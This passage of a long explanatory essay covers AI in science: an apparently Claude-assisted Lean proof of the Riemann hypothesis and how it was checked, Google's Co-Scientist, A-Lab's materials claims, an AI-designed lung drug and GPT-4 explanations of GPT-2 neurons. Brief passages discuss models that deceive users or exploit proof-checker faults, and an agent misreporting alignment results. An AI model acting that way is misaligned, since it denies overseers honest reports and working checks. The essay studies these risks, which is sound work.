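With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fragment-length classifier runs from 56 to 95 percent. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect something other than the disease. One example would be a difference in how clinics collected the blood. Unlike AlphaZero's chess concept, this finding is easy to put into words, but nobody can confirm it by playing a game. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating any mechanism found inside a model as a hypothesis about the world and testing it with new data or experiments that don't depend on the model. For the Alzheimer's result, this would mean studying larger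 groups of patients and doing laboratory work on why the fragments differ.

### Models as teachers

AlphaZero could show the grandmasters its moves but couldn't discuss them. Language models can hold a conversation, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this ability to help people keep up with AI. In agentic interpretability, a model works out what its user knows and misunderstands, then teaches them over a long conversation. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language-model version of AlphaZero teaches a chess player a concept called "super_chess_37". The model would find out what the player already understood, set puzzles slightly beyond that level and answer questions about them.

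There might be no human word for the concept a model could teach. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained models to use new words for particular concepts and then asked the models what the words meant. They tested each description by putting it into a prompt and checking whether it produced the intended behaviour. Some descriptions included words that seemed to people unrelated to the concept but had a similar effect on the model. An explanation can therefore produce the intended behaviour in a model without teaching a person anything.

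Kim and colleagues would instead test the person by asking them to predict how the concept applies to new examples. In chess, they could also check whether the player's rating rises, but alignment researchers would often have only the prediction test. Someone who learned to predict perfectly which answers a model labels safe would show that they understood the model's concept of safety, but not that the answers were safe.

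The proposal also depends on the model's cooperation. Even a cooperative model may not know why it behaves as it does, and Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may be unsuitable for a model that successfully deceives its users. For high-stakes uses such as looking for hidden goals, they think methods that inspect the network directly may work better. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings. A deceptive model would then have to give answers consistent with what the researchers could see inside it. They suggest this for future research and report no experiment testing it.

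## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper that people could read. Mathematicians therefore had less to learn from than the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas through puzzles. A day later, the communities that develop Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end.

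### What the hypothesis says

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number t, about one number in every ln t is prime (ln is the natural logarithm), so adding up 1/ln t for every t from 2 to x gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x. There are 50,847,534 primes up to one billion, and the estimate is about 1,700 too high. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x. The square root of one billion is about 31,600.

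Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. When s is greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all have real part 1/2. Each of them adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave from a zero with real part 0.9 would grow roughly like x to the power 0.9. A single such zero would eventually make the error far larger than it could be if the hypothesis were true.

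### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November. They built on Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, as (x − 3)⁵ does at x = 3. Such polynomials have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge steered the work to a promising setting, and Claude then found a substitute, proposing a very long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

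Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas of the proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three steps. First, the chains of theta lifts, along with much other number theory, put an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. Nearly all the difficulty is in this step. Second, a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would violate that limit, so there are none. Third, the zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

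Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A person chose the problem and the general approach, while Claude supplied the decisive idea and much of the technical work. It is unclear whether Claude could have managed without him. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude, when asked to attack the hypothesis, found a related new result but couldn't settle the question. By the autumn, Alpöge was using an internal model that outsiders couldn't test. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage guesses that Alpöge succeeded both because he was skilled with AI and because he had better models and more computing power.

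### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog Xena. The post lists four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches what people meant, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in the checker.

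A formal statement can look right and be wrong. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a short Lean version that is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

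Alpöge's main theorem uses a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which appeared well over a year before the proof, describes the project that included this statement, so he couldn't have tailored it to his argument. Experts in Lean and number theory had also read it and the definitions it depends on. The statements of some other theorems are much harder to check. The company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

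Alpöge also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. For this result, his release had to supply some of the statements itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and finds that two would be false without a strict inequality, which excludes genuine zeros with real part 0.

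The second question, whether the code compiles, takes a powerful computer to answer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's earlier 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his machine ran out of memory. Anthropic gave him temporary access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof compiled without errors on the day of the release. Within a day, dozens of other people had compiled them and produced the same exported proof.

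Code that compiles may still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. For example, it could define a different statement under the same name. To rule this out, volunteers put the real statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two programs, Comparator and a comparison mode of the checker con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland also found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contained no hidden assumptions.

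That left the possibility of a fault in the kernel, the small program that checks each step of a Lean proof. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes such a fault from a few months earlier. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of the kernel fault. A week-old version of nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language, also accepted it, because of an unrelated fault. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the problem, but the episode showed that two checkers might not be enough.

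By November there were better proof checkers. Claude had written one, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and had also proved that con-leche cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a fault in the software used to build con-leche could still cause an error. Breitner therefore made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof, as did nanoda and Lean's official kernel.

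Claude therefore helped to find the proof and wrote one of the programs that checked it, and Sutherland used Claude to run his checks. This overlap matters little here, because Lean's kernel checked the proof about con-leche and people wrote several of the other checkers. In most fields, shared blind spots would make it a serious weakness. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone asked it to.

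### From a checked proof to an understood one

In August 2026 Tao warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Three months later they had such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It went through the first two of Tao's five stages, generation and verification, in under seven weeks. Experts might have needed years to review an ordinary paper on such a hard problem.

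On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time. It had both a human-readable paper and a Lean version. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, came second. Its general strategy was clear. The researchers had used a computer to build an approximate solution that breaks down, then proved that a true solution lies close to it. But the paper still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

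Alpöge had a text of more than 250,000 pages, drafted with Claude, but decided it was too unreadable to publish. The Lean code has about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and, by Maier's account, no comments. A mathematician who opened it at random could check that one small statement followed from others, but would have little idea why it was needed.

Tao thinks the most valuable stage is the last one, canonicalisation, when a result reaches the textbooks. Mathematicians often need a theory in its finished form before they can apply it, and AI systems learned mathematics from textbooks that people had spent centuries improving. A quick solution might make canonicalisation less likely. Tao (2026) used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example in a September post. Engineers and weather forecasters already model fluids well enough for their purposes, so a solution would change little for them. Mathematicians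 valued the problem mainly for the ideas they might develop while trying to solve it. An AI-generated solution that nobody learned from could spoil the problem as a source of those ideas.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians need proofs they can understand and share. Ordinary proofs contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, but they let readers see for themselves why a theorem is true. This sets mathematics apart from subjects where people must take someone else's word. On this view, 17 million lines of code don't serve the purpose of a proof, even if every line is correct.

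The Riemann proof does not depend on anyone's word in quite that way, because people can run the check themselves. Sutherland gives instructions for doing so in under four minutes on a large computer. Someone who does this trusts software rather than Alpöge, and can compare the results of several independent programs. They still won't learn why the hypothesis is true, so De Toffoli and Duede are right that something important is missing, but calling the triumph "empty" goes too far.

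People can use a theorem before they understand its proof. Thousands of published results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. Maier reports that volunteers soon combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to establish Robin's inequality, a limit on how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. They could do this without following the proof, because they only needed to know that the hypothesis was true.

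Explanations can also come later, and several people began writing them almost at once. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what happened in the first ten days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines, about 58 times shorter than the original. Jimmie Adriazola wrote a 73-page account that identifies the steps it does not verify. Axiom extended the method to other versions of the hypothesis, but its results depend on three published theorems that nobody has yet checked in Lean.

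None of this yet amounts to understanding the whole proof. The longest guide, linked from *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is a 265-page working draft that Rubinstein (2026) wrote with three AI systems. It explains how the Riemann hypothesis follows from a central inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, none of which it proves outright. This makes the structure of the argument clearer but leaves much of the hardest part to the Lean code. Axiom's work suggests that the method is useful elsewhere, but AI did much of that work too, so it is weak evidence that people have understood the method.

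### When the code and the paper differ

Most AI results in mathematics have not had this much scrutiny. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate answer is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computer science. Alpöge had guided Claude for weeks, but OpenAI's model found most of its results from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

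About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without it because of a sign error. But Buzzard found that the Lean code did not always prove a paper's main theorem. For around 38 of 290 theorems, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from partway through. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought it did. When Buzzard wrote in November, nobody had yet asked his four questions about many of the papers, though he had no particular reason to expect failures.

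Even when Lean has checked a proof of the right theorem, the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. An AI system translating a written proof into Lean only has to produce a proof that Lean accepts, so it can replace a vague or wrong step with one that works. The theorem would then be true, but the written proof might still contain the flaw, and its readers would learn an argument that no computer had checked.

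Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, even with the help of one that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This rules out a perfect general translator from mathematical writing into code, but mathematicians can still check a particular translation, which is usually what they need. For the Riemann proof, the difficulty is in translating the code into prose. Lean has checked the code, and AI systems are now helping to write explanations of it, but an explanation could be clear and convincing and still describe an argument that isn't in the code.

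### The 940-page draft

Also on 20 November, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a very different proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page proof without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before releasing it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

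Around ninety people then worked with AI agents to translate the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many errors in a long draft are easy to repair, so the count alone is weak evidence about whether the approach could work. A more serious finding was that the whole argument rests on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so proving that step would be as hard as proving the hypothesis.

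AI was useful here, even though the work was in ordinary mathematical prose, because it could point to a particular statement that a person could then test without reading all 940 pages. If the AI models had found nothing in those eight hours, mathematicians would have had only slightly more reason to believe the proof.

### Theorems about security

Ten days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to resist quantum computers. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, a December 2026 article in The Record, an internal Claude model found the results, and Lean checked the proofs. Three papers supported the security of some lattice systems. The fourth described a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than people had thought possible.

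Lean could establish that the algorithm worked as described, but governments and companies needed to know whether it put their systems at risk. A panel of cryptographers gave a first answer the same day, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). The panel found that the attack does not break the two main US standards, but expected it to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to codes that resist quantum computers.

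The panel could work quickly because cryptographers have precise definitions of what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking a code. The panel also had two specific standards to compare with the new algorithm. Its forecast that the attack will improve is less certain. There is no theorem for how much better the next attack will be, so the panel relied on judgement.

### Stating that a model is safe

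People could trust Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude. Even if Claude had been trying to deceive them, it would have needed a valid proof or a way to fool several different checkers. This property is very attractive to alignment researchers, who may have to use AI systems whose motives they don't know.

They can get the same benefit wherever they can say exactly what they want. For example, Claude wrote both the program con-leche and a proof that it does its job. An AI might similarly write software that keeps other AI agents away from certain files, together with a proof that no request can get past it. People would then need to check that the formal rule covered the right files and that the proof's assumptions about the computer were true, but they wouldn't need to read all the code.

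There is no formal statement of "this model is safe" to prove. Researchers can describe the model itself in Lean, because a neural network is a fixed list of numbers and a set of calculations. But whether the model is safe also depends on what people intend, how they will use it and what its actions will do in the world. Alignment researchers don't yet agree on definitions of honesty or harm, whereas mathematicians had more than a century to settle the definitions behind the Riemann hypothesis.

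They could choose a narrower statement, but then Buzzard's first question becomes the hardest. Suppose a laboratory proves that a model will never output any sentence from a list of dangerous instructions. The model could still give the same instructions in different words. Unlike the faulty version of Fermat's last theorem, this statement would be true, so no failed proof would reveal the mistake. Somebody would have to notice that the statement was too weak. Even a very simple statement can have this problem, which is separate from the danger of safety arguments that people can't follow, discussed in a later section.

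Exact checks may therefore help capabilities research more than alignment research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the methods behind the proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. One proof is limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially since few tests are as reliable as Lean.

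## Hypotheses and materials tested in the laboratory

Biologists and chemists have no equivalent of Lean, so they have to run an experiment and interpret the result to find out whether a drug reduces scarring or whether a powder contains a new compound. The experiment can take years, and misinterpreting the result can make a failed prediction look like a discovery.

### How Co-Scientist ranks ideas

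Google introduced its AI co-scientist in early 2025, and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gave the full account in Nature in May 2026. The system consists of several agents, all based on Google's language model Gemini. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. One agent then searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, another groups similar hypotheses to keep the search varied, and a third reviews each hypothesis for correctness and novelty. A ranking agent runs a tournament, comparing hypotheses two at a time through simulated debates. An evolution agent combines and improves the winners, and the new versions go back into the tournament.

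According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the system's computing goes into checking hypotheses against published papers and data. This checking seems necessary, because in tests by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, the reviewing agent needed a search tool to stop the system from producing ideas that looked new but were implausible.

Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, with no sign of levelling off. On 15 difficult goals, the system's hypotheses also came to be rated higher than the best guesses of the biomedical experts who had set the goals. But the winner of each comparison is chosen by a language model, not determined by rules as in chess. The rising ratings therefore show that the system gets better at producing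 ideas its own judge prefers, and these may not be better ideas.

The researchers also asked experts to rank the answers of four AI systems on 11 of those goals, without telling them which system wrote each answer. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36 (1 is best, 4 is worst). Random ranking would have given every system an average of about 2.5, so its lead is slim, and the laboratory results matter more.

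### A question with an unpublished answer

The best-known test of Co-Scientist involved phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head full of DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most phages can infect only a few kinds of bacteria, because the tail has to fit the bacterium. In *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, O'Hare describes smaller genetic elements, called cf-PICIs, that build their own heads but have no tails. Researchers had found them in more than 200 bacterial species and didn't know how they had spread so widely.

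José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London found through years of experiments that the heads pick up tails from several different phages, and that each kind of tail lets them enter different bacteria. The team had not yet published this when Google invited them to try Co-Scientist. They realised that checking the system's answer to a new question might take years, so they asked one they had already answered (Levey, *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*).

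Within days, the system produced five ranked hypotheses. The first was that the heads interact with the tails of many different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that the first hypothesis matched the mechanism they had confirmed, and that some of the five opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

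Co-Scientist's answer was closer to published work than it first appeared. Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* points out that the team had published a 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails, and that Co-Scientist had this paper. The researchers then believed that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the heads could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer by overlooking the supposed limit that had held the researchers back.

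Penadés agrees that "everything was already published, but in different bits", but says Co-Scientist put the bits together. His team tried several other AI systems, and none found the answer. Some failed even after the team gave them the paper that described it. Penadés has received no funding from Google.

This is a good reply to the claim that the task was trivial, at least for the models of early 2025. Combining published findings is also a large part of ordinary research. But a single success can't show whether the system drops mistaken assumptions more often than correct ones. A system that ignored every limitation in the literature would have solved this problem and given wrong answers to many others. The team also chose a question they knew had an interesting answer, and finding such a question is often a large part of the work.

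Alignment researchers could still use this kind of test. It resembles Carlsmith's proposal to withhold recent physics results from a model, but testing with unpublished results doesn't require changing the training data. Researchers could use fifty such questions from different laboratories, including some where the obvious answer is wrong, to estimate how often the top-ranked hypothesis is right.

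### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

Google's collaborators also used Co-Scientist to look for new uses for existing drugs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, experts chose candidates from the system's suggestions and tested them on cells in the laboratory. Several drugs and combinations killed leukaemia cells at doses relevant to patients. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that such results show only that the system, with expert guidance, generated candidates that did well in laboratory cells. The tests do not show whether any of them would help a patient.

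Gary Peltz's group at Stanford gave Google's Co-Scientist one carefully written prompt about liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue in the liver, and received three classes of drug to try (Dolan, 2025, *Google’s AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*). The group tested them on organoids, which are small clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. Two of the classes reduced scarring. The third didn't, and one of its compounds was too toxic to the organoids to study further. In a caption, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues write that laboratory experiments verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which overstates the results, since the third class failed.

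Peltz also picked two drug targets himself, choosing ones with more published support, and neither worked. This comparison is very small. If Peltz and the system were equally good at choosing, both successes would still fall among the system's three suggestions 30 percent of the time.

Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, objected that all the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. "There is nothing new here," he told a reporter. Peltz later searched the literature for vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that had done well in his tests. He found that, of more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, seven mentioned the drug and only two reported testing it directly. So the idea of using vorinostat for liver fibrosis was not new, but few people had followed it up. A system that finds neglected ideas in a huge literature would be useful even if it never produced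 new ones.

Peltz's group is now testing whether vorinostat can reduce scarring that is already established, which is closer to what a patient would need. Dolan notes that laboratories don't have the resources to test every promising suggestion from a system like this, so an experienced scientist still has to choose among them.

### The materials that A-Lab made

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them likely to be stable. A compound counts as stable in these calculations if no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements would have lower energy. At the same time, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders and software identifies the products. The team reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. The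 team took the targets from an existing database, the Materials Project, and cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's predictions.

Chemists challenged both announcements. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that the compounds GNoME predicted were novel, credible and useful all at once. Kohli, a research leader at Google DeepMind, still describes GNoME as "charting new universes of stable materials" in the 2026 essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, although most of those materials exist only as calculations.

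The dispute about A-Lab was over whether compounds that had actually been made were new. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026), Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues re-examined A-Lab's data in 2024 and concluded that none of them was. About two thirds were more likely to be known compounds that the software had mistaken for the predicted ones, and other scientists had already reported most of the rest.

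In a 2026 correction, the A-Lab team reduced its count to 36 successes out of 57 targets, after judging four of 40 reported successes inconclusive. The team said that by "new" it had meant new to its prediction platform, and that it had counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes. This narrows the disagreement, because the two groups were partly answering different questions. A-Lab's robots seem to have made many of their targets, or something close to them, without people working out each recipe. That is an achievement in automation, but the robots did not discover 41 materials that nobody had made before.

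### How software can mistake an old material for a new one

The calculations behind these databases predict ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions. In a real crystal, two elements may share the same positions at random. For comparison, a row of alternating red and blue bricks has a pattern that repeats every two bricks. If someone lays the same bricks in random order, they are still evenly spaced, but the two-brick pattern is gone. Chemists usually treat an ordered compound and its disordered version as different materials.

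Chemists tell an ordered arrangement from a mixed one by shining X-rays at a powder and measuring the angles at which the rays scatter. The regular spacing of the atoms produces strong lines in both cases, and the ordered arrangement adds some extra lines, which can be weak. Di Gianluca and colleagues give an example from their own laboratory, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium. If molybdenum and iridium had taken separate places, as the database predicted, an extra line would have appeared at 23.6 degrees. There wasn't one, so the two elements had mixed.

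A program that fits only the predicted, ordered crystal to the measurements can easily miss disorder in the sample. The strong lines match, so it reports that the robots have made the target. If the database lists the ordered version as hypothetical, a search for earlier reports finds nothing, and the compound is recorded as new. The conclusion can be wrong even when each step works as designed. The remedy is to fit both versions and see which describes the data better.

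An AI agent that runs alignment experiments could make a similar mistake. Suppose it trains a model to be more honest and scores each answer as a lie or not a lie. If the training has instead taught the model to avoid difficult questions, the number of lies will fall and the agent will report success. To catch this, someone would have to think of evasion as a possible explanation and count evasive answers separately.

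### Testing 34 predicted compounds

Di Gianluca and colleagues, physicists at the University of Florida, tested how often the databases are right. They chose 34 compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as stable or nearly stable, and tried to make each one by melting its elements together with an electric arc. They counted a prediction as successful only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

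Three compounds, all containing platinum, clearly passed. A fourth, made of yttrium, cobalt and silicon, formed an ordered crystal that nobody had described. However, its structure differed from the predicted one, and a 1974 paper had already listed its composition. Ten targets formed disordered relatives of the predicted crystals, and eleven separated into mixtures of other substances. Three more were already known, which the researchers discovered only after a more thorough literature search. One of these was in the standard collection of known crystal structures, even though the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical".

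A different method might produce some of the other compounds, so the low success rate doesn't show that they can't exist. But it does show that a list of compounds predicted to be stable can include many that researchers fail to make. A simple filter, using a separate model that estimates the chance of disorder from a compound's formula, would have helped. The model put that chance above 50 percent for nine of the ten disordered targets, and at 20 percent or less for the three clear successes. The filter would not have removed most of the targets that broke up into mixtures.

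Other groups' results vary widely. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, while Narayan and colleagues made none of 15. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that Gautier's group succeeded because it kept to a single family of compounds, where chemists already have good intuitions about what is stable. If so, human understanding helped people choose which predictions to test, even though a computer had done the calculations.

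### A drug that still needs years of trials

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has advanced much further in testing than Co-Scientist's suggestions. Insilico Medicine used one AI program to identify the protein TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that the company identified the drug candidate in 18 months and finished the first small human trials 30 months after it began looking for a target.

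The next trial gave 17 patients a placebo and 54 patients rentosertib, in three groups with different dosing schedules. The main measure of benefit was how much air a patient could force out after a deep breath. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks among patients taking 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) describes the side effects as manageable. The result is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 people, and highlighting one of three small treatment groups tends to exaggerate a drug's effect.

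On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that regulators usually want before they approve a drug. The trial will follow about 320 patients for a year, and Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. AI probably saved time at the start, but even if the company had found the drug in a day instead of 18 months, patients would get it at most 18 months sooner.

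### Measuring whether AI speeds up discovery

Many scientists now have more ideas than they can test. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. This fits the experience of Peltz's group, though a backlog can also grow because a laboratory loses funding or because AI suggests many ideas that aren't worth testing.

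A survey like this is good evidence of how scientists use AI and where they feel held up. It is weaker evidence of hours saved, because people have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. It also can't show how much faster scientists are making discoveries, since someone who writes papers in half the time may be publishing twice as many useful results or padding the same ones.

For a few months in 2024 and 2025, a paper by a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) seemed to provide much better evidence, but MIT has since said its data cannot be trusted. The paper described the introduction of AI at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, it claimed that teams with AI produced 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent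 more product innovations. These figures looked more reliable than estimates of time saved because they were presented as counts of what the researchers had produced.

The paper spread quickly, although no journal had accepted it. Nature covered it, and Google DeepMind's policy essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) linked to it. In a footnote, the student had thanked two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Both came to doubt the research and took their concerns to the university.

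In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked the preprint site to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that they were speaking publicly because the paper was already influencing projections about AI and science. Some outlets corrected their coverage, including Quanta Magazine, whose *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) now opens with a note about MIT's findings.

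MIT's statement means that nobody should rely on this paper as evidence that AI speeds up materials research, though AI may still do so. Chemists were able to re-examine A-Lab's X-ray data and explain what they thought was wrong with it. But MIT, citing student privacy, didn't publish its review's findings, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the paper's data, if any, was real.

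## AI tools that explain and audit AI models

Researchers who study AI models can collect data far more easily than biologists or chemists can. They can record every number a neural network calculates, run the network again on the same input, and change one number to see what happens. But a large model has billions of numbers, and none are labeled with their meaning. People can examine only a small fraction of them by hand, so since 2023 researchers have increasingly used language models for this work.

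### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). Neurons are the small units that make up a network. As the model reads, each neuron produces a number, called its activation, which is higher for some pieces of text than for others.

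The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* describes a three-step method. GPT-4 looked at passages of text along with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, for example that the neuron responds to words about Canada. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. Finally, the researchers scored the explanation by how well these predictions matched the real activations.

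OpenAI reported in a summary with the same title that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did.

Even a high score showed only that an explanation predicted when a neuron was active, not what the neuron did. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Jing Huang and colleagues later took highly rated explanations and checked whether each neuron responded to everything its explanation covered and nothing else, and whether changing the neuron had the effect the explanation implied. Even the best-rated explanations often failed these tests.

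This method is now mainly of historical interest. Many researchers moved on to sparse autoencoders, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders break the activity of a whole layer into many features that are usually easier to interpret, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. Newer tools include agents that choose their own experiments and models that translate a layer's activity directly into sentences.

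### An agent that had seen the answer

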